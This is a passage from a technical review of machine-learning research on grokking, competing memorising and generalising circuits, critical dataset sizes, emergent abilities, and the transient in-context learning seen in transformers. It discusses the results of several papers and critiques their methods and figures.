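Width probably explains little of the rest. Varma and colleagues' networks had a width of 128, and Huang and colleagues' widest networks had a width of 100. The networks of width 100 did not fully generalise with 2,600 pairs, but one of Varma and colleagues' networks did with 1,532. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 lowered the data requirement by about 1,000 pairs, so the smaller increase from 100 to 128 is unlikely to lower it by another 1,000.

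Training time is the more likely reason. Varma and colleagues trained for tens of millions of epochs near the threshold. Huang and colleagues do not say how long their runs were, but the only specific stretch of training they describe is between epochs 30,000 and 40,000. The time to grok rises steeply as the training set shrinks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found an increase even when the share of a modular arithmetic table used for training fell from 33% to 30%.

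Nanda and colleagues' networks needed about 10,000 epochs to generalise when trained on 30% of the table. If training time rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed, as in Power and colleagues' permutation task, a network trained on 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table, would need roughly 4 to 15 million epochs. Varma and colleagues' run with that many pairs took about 18 million to generalise fully, so the estimate is about right. For 2,600 pairs, the same calculation gives 260,000 to 500,000 epochs. In shorter runs, many networks would appear to be below the critical dataset size when they only needed more training.

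Grokking is possible with a smaller share of the table than 3,000 pairs modulo 113, which is about 23%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% as its standard setting, or 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97.

Limited training time could also make the threshold seem to fall with width if narrower networks learn the rule more slowly. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), the time to grok varied tenfold across widths from 24 to 128, and some runs did not generalise in the time allowed. But Kataria's fit suggests that speed explains only part of the trend. In that fit, about 10% more data makes up for halving the width, or roughly 300 pairs on top of 3,000, whereas Huang and colleagues found a difference of 1,000.

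Starting from networks that have already learned the rule could separate the two explanations. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking runs, such networks needed less than half as much data as a network starting from random weights. If networks of width 32 also kept the rule with far fewer than 4,000 pairs, Huang and colleagues' threshold would be mostly a limit on training time. Repeating the test at several widths would show whether the critical dataset size really falls.

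### Learning addition alongside random labels

Huang and colleagues then trained networks on a mix of 3,000 addition pairs and between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction pairs with random answers, which a network can only memorise. Each task had its own operator symbol. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

The smallest of these networks learned addition when trained on the 3,000 addition pairs alone. When the training set also included subtraction pairs with random labels, test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large. Huang and colleagues explain that no rule can replace the memorised subtraction answers, so a small network continues to memorise the answers to both tasks. A sufficiently large network has spare parameters for computing sums.

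Doubling the number of random labels made little difference to the network size at which addition appeared. If addition appeared in larger networks mainly because they had spare capacity, more random labels should have required a larger network. The tested sizes may have been too far apart to reveal a shift, but the result is still evidence against a simple capacity limit.

The choice of 3,000 addition pairs probably exaggerated the effect, because a network of width 64 needed about that many to generalise and even slight interference could have prevented it. Doshi and colleagues' network learned addition from about 3,060 correct pairs while memorising about 1,650 random answers, so random labels do not always stop a small network from learning the rule. However, their experiment had a different design, and their correct pairs covered about a third of the addition table, compared with less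 than a quarter here. Repeating the mixed-task experiment with 5,000 addition pairs would show how much of the effect comes from being near the threshold.

The factor of 1,570 is not a precise threshold either. It may just compare the two ends of the tested range, since by a rough count the largest network has about 1,580 times as many weights as the smallest. Width and depth also increased together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Huang and colleagues also trained three networks of each kind and reported only the best. If 10% of networks of some size learned addition, all three would still fail 73% of the time, and that size would appear unable to learn it.

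In a follow-up experiment, Huang and colleagues divided the neurons of the MLP layers into two groups and used one group only for addition and the other only for the random labels. Addition then appeared in much smaller networks. They take this as support for their explanation, but it points more specifically to interference in shared weights. The division left fewer neurons for addition, so a shortage of neurons cannot be why the smaller networks had failed to learn it.

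### Do abilities really emerge with size?

An emergent ability, in the usual sense, is one that small language models lack and larger ones have. Huang and colleagues suggest that their mixed-task experiment may help explain such abilities, because a language model also has to memorise a vast number of facts while it learns general skills. They tested only arithmetic tasks, so the comparison with language models is an analogy.

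According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get ten tokens right to earn any credit, and each token is right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Zhao and colleagues also report that Schaeffer and colleagues still counted as emergent 8% of the most abruptly improving tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests.

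Modular addition has one-token answers, so this form of the critique does not apply to the mixed-task experiment. But accuracy still has a threshold, because an answer counts as correct only when its logit is the highest. Reporting the test loss as well would show whether the larger networks improved gradually before any of their answers became correct.

Zhao and colleagues offer a third view, that individual models really do jump but the chance of a jump changes gradually with size. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that succeeded and one of networks that failed. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs changed much more smoothly. A researcher who trained only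 one model of each size could therefore see either steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so the metric critique does not explain them. The smallest successful networks had three layers when depth varied and two attention heads per layer when width varied. These sizes were well below those at which most seeds succeeded.

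Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 language models to random values and trained them again. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10%, their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored 25% or higher when trained on the 10% mixture.

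The split was visible in accuracy and statistically significant in the loss. But a score near zero mostly means that a model did not answer in the required format, so the skill that emerged was largely giving a valid multiple-choice answer. The models were also derived from existing ones, and their earlier layers still contained what they had learned before. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about how knowledge or reasoning emerges in a model trained from scratch.

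Another of their experiments is closer to circuit competition. They trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two possible rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. When 90% of the other training sentences were chosen to encourage the correct rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some fell to 0%, consistently applying the wrong rule. Larger size made the networks more consistent, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed.

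## Learning speed: which circuit forms first

Song and Ye use learning speed to explain why networks with ample capacity to memorise can still generalise immediately. On their account, a network memorises first only if memorising takes less time than learning the rule.

Song and Ye claimed in an earlier conference abstract, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, that grokking emerges close to the model size at which the two times are equal. In the current version, they make the more modest claim that these two sizes are correlated, with a systematic offset.

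### The two times

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on division modulo a prime $p$. They used half of the $p(p-1)$ possible pairs for training and varied the number of parameters $P$ by changing the width.

The memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The randomly labelled dataset has as many examples as the arithmetic training set, so its labels hold the same amount of information. The generalisation time is the number of epochs the network needs to reach 99% validation accuracy on division.

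To see whether a network groks, the researchers separately measured the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy within a single run on division. They call grokking consistent at a given model size if all ten seeds show a positive delay. A delay of one epoch counts, whereas the delays in Nanda and colleagues' experiments lasted thousands of epochs.

They also estimated capacity by training small models on larger and larger random datasets until the models stored no more information. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. The largest of these models had only about 21,000 parameters, so applying this figure to the sizes at which grokking begins is an extrapolation.

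As the number of parameters rises, the networks pass through three regimes. The smallest networks fit neither the training pairs nor the held-out pairs. Larger ones generalise as soon as they fit the training set. Training accuracy reaches its threshold before held-out accuracy in every seed only in still larger networks. The middle regime extends well beyond the size at which a network should be able to memorise the training set.

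### A worked case

For $p = 113$, the training set has 6,328 pairs. The network's output is one of 115 tokens (the 113 numbers and two symbols), so a random label holds $\log_2 115 \approx 6.85$ bits, and all the labels hold about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network with about 55,000 parameters should be able to store them.

From runs on ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye fitted two laws:

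$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.02\times10^{8}\,p^{-0.452}\,P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.94\,e^{15.5 f}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. With 200,000 parameters, for instance, the capacity is about 157,000 bits and $f$ is 0.28.

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 210 | 125 |
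| 243,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | 25 | 57 |

Doubling the network from 200,000 to 400,000 parameters makes memorisation more than eight times as fast but generalisation only about twice as fast. Memorisation and generalisation take the same time at roughly 243,000 parameters, more than four times the size at which the network should be able to fit the labels.

Nominal capacity is a poor guide to whether memorisation can compete with generalisation. A smaller network, with about 99,000 parameters, should have nearly twice the capacity it needs to memorise the random labels, but neither of two runs fitted them in 30,000 epochs. The generalisation law predicts that a network of this size will generalise in about 270 epochs, long before it could memorise the labels.

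The crossing point is much less certain than it looks in the table. Song and Ye fitted the memorisation law to networks whose labels fill at least 22% of the capacity, so the value for 400,000 parameters is an extrapolation. They also fitted a law over a wider range, which gives 56 epochs instead of 25 at that size and would move the crossing to about 380,000 parameters. The crossing also depends on how memorisation is scored. They measured training accuracy with dropout switched on, and switching it off made memorisation two to fourteen times faster, with the largest effect in narrow networks.

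In the actual runs for $p = 113$, all ten seeds already showed a delay at about 138,000 parameters. The laws give roughly 1,470 epochs for memorisation at that size and 190 for generalisation, so there should have been no delay. The delay probably appeared because real division pairs are easier to fit than random labels, since a partly formed rule also helps the network fit the training pairs. The shortest delay was two epochs, which is very weak evidence that the network memorised its training set before it learned the rule.

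### Where the two laws come from

Song and Ye offer a possible reason for the exponential in the memorisation law. An update that helps with one example can disturb examples the network has already stored. Suppose that protecting each stored example blocks $c$ of the $P$ directions in which the weights can move. On average, an update then keeps a fraction $1 - c/P$ of its squared length for each stored example, and after $n$ examples it keeps

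$$\left(1-\frac{c}{P}\right)^n \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

If learning speed is proportional to the number of directions still unblocked, the time to memorise grows exponentially with the number of examples per parameter. Setting $c$, the number of directions each example blocks, to the number of wrong answers (114 here) gives an exponent of about $13f$, fairly close to the fitted $15.5f$. But the researchers chose this value of $c$ after seeing the data, and they did not measure how many directions an example actually blocks.

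Song and Ye have no comparable derivation for the effect of model size on generalisation time. Under their law, doubling the width of their networks, which nearly quadruples the number of parameters, should make generalisation more than four times as fast. In Kataria's fit, the factor is only about 1.2. Song and Ye also found a weak effect in four single-seed runs, where validation time fell with only the 0.12th power of the width. Their law is therefore best taken as a description of the runs they fitted.

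The two works agree better on weight decay. Generalisation time was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of weight decay in Song and Ye's transformers, with an exponent of −0.51, and Kataria's exponent is −0.64. The exponent is −1 in Lyu and colleagues' formula, where weight decay has to shrink large starting weights, so shrinking weights at a constant rate cannot fully explain the delay in these networks.

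### How well the crossing predicts grokking

For each of the ten primes, Song and Ye compared the model size at which the measured curves cross with the size of the smallest model that grokked consistently. The rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.988, where 1 means they order the primes identically. In the median case, consistent grokking began at a size about 32% below the crossing. The crossing predicted the onset of consistent grokking better than the prime alone did, and better than the size at which the training set should fit into the network.

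Changing the other settings gave weaker results, mainly because the researchers often could not find both the crossing and the onset. One unfinished run in a smaller model can leave the onset undetermined.

| What they changed | Cases with both sizes located | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 14 of 25 | 0.98 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 |
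| Scale of the starting weights | 5 of 15 | 0.70 |
| Depth | 2 of 25 | too few cases |
| Task: addition | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Task: multiplication | 5 of 5 | 0.90 |

The results for depth and starting weights are inconclusive. This gap is serious because Kumar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both consider the starting weights a main cause of grokking. The offset also changes with the settings. With a weight decay of 0.01, the onset was typically 78% below the crossing. For weight decay and learning rate, knowing the crossing did not detectably improve predictions made from the prime and the setting alone.

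### A limit near $p = 168$

The fitted laws also imply that grokking should disappear for large enough primes. A larger prime means more labels to memorise, so the crossing moves to larger models. But generalisation also gets faster as models grow, while the fitted memorisation time never falls below 2.94 epochs. Above some prime, memorisation would therefore be slower than generalisation at every model size.

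To find this point, set the two times equal and write $x = 15.5f$. The condition becomes

$$x - 1.11\ln x = R(p)$$

where $R(p)$ collects everything that depends only on the prime. The left side is smallest at $x = 1.11$, and $R(p)$ falls as $p$ grows. For smaller primes, the equation has two solutions, and consistent grokking should occur between the two corresponding model sizes. The solutions merge at $p \approx 168$, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193, and beyond that there are none.

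Song and Ye then trained models on larger primes. The range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrowed, but it still included three sizes for $p = 173$ and one size each for 181 and 191. They found no sizes with consistent grokking at 193, 197 or 199. The measured times still crossed at six primes from 173 to 197, contrary to the fitted laws, which predict no crossing there.

The limit is probably less sharp than the measurements suggest. At the point where the solutions merge, the laws give about nine epochs for both memorisation and generalisation. A network could memorise first and still generalise within the same epoch, which would count as no delay. Requiring all ten seeds to agree also hides delays in individual runs. At $p = 197$, one model size showed a delay in eight of ten runs, so grokking had not vanished there.

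A more convincing test kept the prime at 197 and trained on a smaller share of the pairs. This leaves fewer labels to memorise, so consistent grokking should return. It returned at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. Generalisation also takes longer with less data, so the result does not show that faster memorisation alone was responsible.

### Why generalisation time is not free of memorisation

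Training on random labels isolates memorisation, but there is no comparable dataset for generalisation. A network learning division can also memorise answers, and the measured generalisation time includes any effect this has on how fast it learns the rule. Memorisation may slow that learning by leaving little loss to reduce.

The comparison is partly circular. If early memorisation delays the rule, a large network's generalisation time may exceed its memorisation time because it memorised first. The generalisation time and the delay are also measured from the same validation curve, so part of their correlation comes from how they are measured. Song and Ye acknowledge both problems and leave interference between memorisation and generalisation to later work.

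A difference in learning speed also cannot explain why a network abandons a memorised solution that already fits the training set. Varma and colleagues attribute this change to the generalising circuit's greater efficiency, and they assume that this circuit forms more slowly. Song and Ye's results suggest that this assumption fails in small networks. The two accounts are compatible because speed explains the order in which the circuits appear and efficiency explains which one lasts.

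### Races between solutions that all generalise

Learning speed also matters when every competing mechanism computes the correct rule. In modular arithmetic, for example, the network has to settle on a few of the many frequencies that would work. Frequencies also work for division, because every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number. Dividing two numbers subtracts their exponents, which the network can treat as angles.

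Song and Ye followed these frequencies in a run with $p = 113$. By epoch 40, the frequencies that dominated at the end already had twice the average share of the embedding's strength. The network did not fit its training set until about epoch 55, and it generalised at about epoch 95. In eight of ten networks, the eventual winners had started with an above-average share, but only by about 6%. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) likewise found that in modular addition, frequencies with a larger initial signal or gradient are more likely to survive.

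In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analyze exactly a race in which the more general solution is learned faster. They study gated deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose gates turn parts of the network on or off for each input. They set the gates by hand.

Their task has $M$ input domains and $M$ output domains, and the same mapping applies on all $M^2$ possible routes from an input domain to an output domain. A network can build a separate pathway for each route or send all routes through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the trained routes perfectly, but only the shared one works on routes absent from training.

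If $q$ routes share a hidden layer and training covers all of them, the strengths of the connections change as

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt q}{M^2}\,B_2B_1\left[S-B_2B_1^2D\right], \qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{q}{M^2}\,B_1^2\left[S-B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

$B_1$ is the strength in the input and output layers, $B_2$ is the strength in the hidden layer, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. $S$ and $D$ describe the data, and the bracketed term is the remaining error. With ten domains on each side, the factor in front of the hidden layer's equation is 1/100 for a separate pathway and 1 for a fully shared one, because every route trains the shared layer. The factor for the input and output layers is 1/100 for a separate pathway and 1/10 for a fully shared one. In a network with both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown, which leaves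 little error to train them.

Sharing has less of an advantage when training pairs each input domain with only a few output domains, because few routes then train the shared layer and separate pathways can learn as quickly. In simulations with ten domains, the shared solution won reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold in networks that classified transformed images, where one image collection had 1,600 possible routes and another had 10,000.

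The equations contain no weight decay, so differences in learning speed alone can produce a threshold in the amount of training data. Such a threshold is therefore not enough by itself to support Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory. Ungrokking is better evidence for the theory, because a network in this model would keep the shared pathway once it had built it.

Saxe and colleagues' result also shows that memorisation does not always form faster. The gates probably matter, since they reduce the coordination that makes the rule slow to form in modular arithmetic. Small starting weights are also necessary. With large ones, training was lazy, and the networks learned every trained route but did not transfer to new ones.

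### Competing induction heads

The same kind of starvation occurs in transformers. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to predict the second token of a pair. The model could recall the first token's usual partner from its weights or use an induction head to copy the partner from an earlier pair in the input. Recall formed first. It needs one connection, while the induction head needs three that work together.

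They prove that a fully formed recall circuit reduces the gradient for the induction head to a fraction

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its former size. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, for which the network has stored no partner, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining queries in which the usual partner is wrong. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, because recall already answers the other 81% of queries. The result holds exactly only in the limit of very confident recall and a very large vocabulary. In this setting, starvation delays the induction head but does not prevent it.

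A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve the task with any of three induction heads, which use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two connections and recorded which circuit won.

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 benefited from a large starting value for its own connection, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large starting value for a connection it does not use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed large starting values for both connections, although only one belongs to it. The initial strength of a circuit's own parts was therefore not enough to predict which circuit would win.

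The researchers attribute this to how the circuits interact. The two that start in layer 1 share the head that looks at the previous token, so training one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers for different purposes and competes with both. If it starts strong, it may hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and thereby help the one in layers 1 and 2.

This would also explain why small changes in the starting values abruptly switched which circuit won when the circuits competed, but not when they cooperated. The training curves seem to support this explanation, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the pattern. Sharing a part does not guarantee cooperation, since the circuit in layers 1 and 3 does not cooperate with the one in layers 2 and 3, even though both read their answer from layer 3.

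### How the learning rule shapes the winning circuit

The training method can change the form of the winning circuit even when the circuit implements the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They varied the learning rule, which consists of a method for calculating each neuron's learning signal and an optimiser that turns those signals into weight changes.

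To measure how widely a circuit is spread, they used the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated the effective number of neurons:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The number of effective neurons is 256 if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 neurons were almost unused. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254. Both kinds of network added numbers using the same angle-based method. Rescaling lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%.

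The explanation is that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough relative to its weight decay. Sager and colleagues checked this by adjusting only the decay of each neuron, which spread the circuit just as widely. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay fixed, the circuit stayed concentrated.

These results bear on Merrill and colleagues' picture of grokking, in which a sparse subnetwork displaces a dense one. With Adam, the layer used nearly all its neurons when it first fitted the training set and only about 150 to 170 by the time it generalised, which looks like displacement. The networks with equalised signals also grokked, but they were still using almost every neuron. So on modular addition, the circuit can shrink as the network generalises, but generalisation doesn't require it.

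Circuit size can also change after an early race between circuits. After a network had grokked, the researchers switched it to equalised signals, and the circuit spread to more than 95% of the maximum effective number within 300 epochs while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

Some learning rules prevent the generalising circuit from becoming dominant. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights, fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The same happened when the optimiser used only the sign of each gradient. Sager and colleagues found that these networks retained large weights in directions that do not affect their answers on the training data, whereas weight decay had removed most of these weights in the networks that grokked. This fits the view that weight decay removes weights the training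 data do not require, but among runs with the same learning rule, the amount of leftover weight did not predict which would grok.

Each form of the circuit is better for some purposes. The concentrated circuit kept test accuracy above 90% until the researchers had removed 62% of its neurons, starting with the weakest, compared with 20% for the distributed circuit. When they removed the most important neurons first, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 neurons in the concentrated circuit and 61 in the distributed one. The concentrated network also learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the distributed network and 1,410 for one trained from scratch. About two thirds of its advantage over the distributed network came from neurons it had barely used for addition.

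## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Musat and colleagues' transformers first learned to recall from their weights, which delayed the formation of the induction head. In the task with handwritten characters, the network instead learns to copy labels from the context first, and much later comes to rely on labels stored in its weights, even though copying still gives the right answer.

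### Training data that favour in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* to study why language models acquire ICL without being trained for it. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. They varied the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the query character appeared three times among the eight context images. In the other sequences they picked characters at random, so the context almost never contained the answer and the network had to rely on a label stored in its weights. With more bursty sequences, the networks became better at ICL and worse at IWL.

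The number of characters also mattered. With 90% of the sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. Adding rotated and mirrored copies brought the total to 12,800 and improved ICL again. Each character appears less often in a larger set, but this does not fully explain the weaker IWL, because a network trained on 1,600 characters was still much worse at recalling their labels after the same number of appearances per character.

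Varying each character's images by adding noise strengthened ICL. The noise made both strategies harder, but it hampered IWL more. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one of them within a sequence, also helped ICL.

In all these experiments, one strategy gained at the expense of the other. Chan, Santoro and colleagues got single networks to use both strategies by making some characters much more common than others. They made the frequency of the character at rank $x$ proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, which is called a Zipf distribution. With $\alpha = 0$, all characters are equally common, and the networks used only ICL. With $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters make up about 29% of the draws. The networks stored the labels of those ten and still used ICL on new characters. A larger exponent weakened ICL. Word frequencies in natural languages have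 an exponent of about 1, which may help explain why language models have both abilities.

ICL depended on the architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never acquired ICL from the same sequences, even with as many parameters as the transformer.

### The rise and fall

Chan, Santoro and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million, with two seeds per setting. Their standard transformer had 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 64, and they trained it together with a small image network. All training sequences were bursty.

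ICL peaked after step 500,000, where the earlier runs had ended. It then gradually declined until it disappeared. The training loss kept falling during the decline, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed it.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues had already seen ICL fade when fewer sequences were bursty. That was less surprising, because copying cannot solve sequences whose context lacks the answer, so the network also has to store labels. In Singh and colleagues' runs, copying could solve every training sequence.

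Overfitting to particular sequences cannot explain the change. At 32 sequences per step, 50 million steps use 1.6 billion of about $1.9\times10^{27}$ possible sequences, so the same sequence practically never appears twice. But each of the 1,600 characters is the query about a million times.

Accuracy on the IWL test rose only slowly, even though training accuracy was 100%. This test removes the correct label from the context, which never happened in training. In shorter runs with a fixed image network, Singh and colleagues put the correct label back into the context, next to a different character, and accuracy rose sooner. The stored associations apparently helped the network choose among the labels in the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) and identifies it as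 the strategy that competes with ICL.

A stricter test of ICL swaps the usual labels of two characters, so that copying a label from the context and recalling it from training give opposite answers. With 1,600 characters, the networks never followed the context more than half the time. With 12,800, they did for a while, but then their accuracy fell, even though the standard test still showed no decline. So when ICL seems to fade depends partly on how directly the labels in the test's context conflict with the stored ones.

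### What changes the peak and the decline

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with different networks and datasets. Whenever ICL appeared in the runs below, it later declined.

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent trend | about as fast |
| Wider residual stream | higher | slower |
| 10, 15, then 20 drawings per character | higher | faster |
| 1,600 to 12,800 characters | higher | slower |
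| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | much later | slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | no ICL | – |

Adding characters and adding images per character both enlarge the dataset, but they affect the decline of ICL differently. The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, and the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. ICL reached a higher peak and declined more slowly with more characters, perhaps because the network then sees each character less often.

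ICL also fades when the inputs are not images. When the researchers replaced the characters with groups of similar token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models, ICL peaked lower and faded sooner. It faded on all eight datasets they made this way, although with one set of starting weights it never appeared. These networks still learned only to label items, so the result is weak evidence about how ICL develops in a language model.

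### Evidence that the two strategies compete

ICL lasted longer in networks with a wider residual stream, as it should if ICL and IWL compete for space there. But a wider stream might simply make a network better at ICL, with no competition involved.

Singh and colleagues checked this by training networks on sequences that only one of the strategies could solve. Greater width consistently helped networks that had to use IWL, but not those that had to use ICL. They concluded that width prolongs ICL in the mixed task by reducing interference from IWL. This inference is reasonable but slightly surprising, since a change that helps IWL might be expected to speed up its takeover. The evidence is indirect because the control tested each strategy alone. A wider stream also usually comes with wider MLP layers, so the scarce resource might not be the stream.

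The other experiment comes closer to the test proposed earlier for circuit competition, which is to hinder one circuit during training and see whether the other benefits. The researchers applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalised the attention layers, but it declined much less when they penalised the MLP layers or the image network. Other work had found that MLP layers store much of a transformer's information about particular items, so penalising them probably hindered IWL and thereby preserved ICL.

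This is good evidence that the growth of IWL causes the decline of ICL. It does not show that the two need the same weights or the same part of the residual stream. The network still has to fit the training set, so making labels harder to store would favor continued copying even if the network had room for both.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) hindered stored associations more drastically, by deleting them. They studied what they call structural ICL, which works even on a token with a random embedding because it uses only the token's place in the context. In their main task, a small transformer had to use word order to tell which of two words was a noun and which was an adjective. A tenth of the words could be either, so stored word classes alone gave at most 95% accuracy. When no words were ambiguous, no in-context solution appeared.

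Structural ICL rose early in training and then vanished, even in networks that kept using context for familiar words. When the researchers reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, structural ICL persisted and became almost perfect, but the network could no longer store anything in its embeddings. So they also tried stopping the resets partway through training. With a suitable stopping point, the network used stored associations for common words and the context for rare or new ones. L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, did not preserve structural ICL.

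Resetting embeddings makes the result hard to interpret because it both removes stored associations and trains the network on random embeddings, which the test requires it to handle. The runs in which the resets stopped are more informative. In those runs, stored associations grew back for common words and structural ICL survived, so one strategy can grow without displacing the other.

Anand and colleagues also found that the MultiBERTs, a set of language models with published checkpoints, lose structural ICL early in training. They trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's activations, then tested it on sentences of the form "The dog is happy" with random embeddings inserted. The classifier's accuracy rose early in the model's training and fell to chance by the end. Such a classifier shows what information can easily be read from the activations, but not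 whether the model uses it.

### When stored labels give the lower error

Competition explains how one strategy could displace the other, but not why in-weights learning (IWL) should win when both solve the task. Singh and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is too soft. An attention head gives some attention to every item in the context, so wrong labels interfere with the answer. A label stored in the weights avoids this interference and allows greater confidence, which lowers the cross-entropy loss even at 100% accuracy.

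Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, make this idea precise in a simplified model with two separate predictors:

$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x) + \bigl(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\bigr)\,h(\tilde x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the whole sequence and $x$ is the query alone. The in-weights predictor $g$ stores a table of labels for each query, the in-context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the context, weighted by their items' similarity to the query, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on each predictor. They prove that ordinary gradient-based training of $\alpha$ comes, on average, to favor whichever predictor has had the lower error on that input. The favored predictor can therefore differ between common and rare items.

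The error of $g$ shrinks as the network sees the same query more often, but the error of $h$ has a floor. If $k$ of the $L$ labels in the context are wrong for the query, the cross-entropy of $h$ is at least

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt B}}+\epsilon(C-1)$$

where $C$ is the number of possible labels, $\epsilon$ is a small probability that $h$ gives to every label, and $B$ limits how sharply it can focus. Take a context with three matching labels out of eight, as in the bursty sequences, and the values $C = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $B = 1$ that Chan, Chen and colleagues use as an illustration. An item that matches the query can then get at most 7.4 times the weight of one that does not, and the floor is about 0.19. If a query has its usual label 99.9% of the time, the loss of $g$ after $n$ appearances is roughly $0.010 + 4.5\ln n/n$, leaving out a smaller term. It drops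 below the floor after about 120 appearances.

The crossing point depends heavily on the assumed sharpness. With $B = 9$, the maximum ratio is about 400, the floor falls to 0.013, and $g$ needs around 14,500 appearances. So even slight remaining softness can eventually make IWL better, but the time this takes could vary greatly. In a real transformer, later layers might also sharpen a blurred answer, which the simplified model leaves out.

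To test the theory, Chan, Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on ten artificial classes, five common and five rare. They trained other networks on sequences where the context always helped or never helped, to estimate how well each strategy could do at each dataset size. In-context learning faded at about the dataset size where in-weight learning caught up, and it faded sooner for the common classes. When the inputs were noisy enough, in-weight learning never caught up and in-context learning did not fade.

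Label noise can favour either copying the label from the context or recalling the usual label. Suppose there are two possible labels and 10% of labels are wrong. If errors in the context label and the target label are independent, copying fails 18% of the time, while recall fails only 10% of the time. If the context label always matches the target label, copying never fails.

The theory fit the Omniglot results less well. With very noisy images, IWL never reached a lower error than ICL, but the transformer still lost ICL as the dataset grew. Lower error is therefore not the only reason for the switch, unless the separately trained networks poorly reflected what each strategy could achieve.

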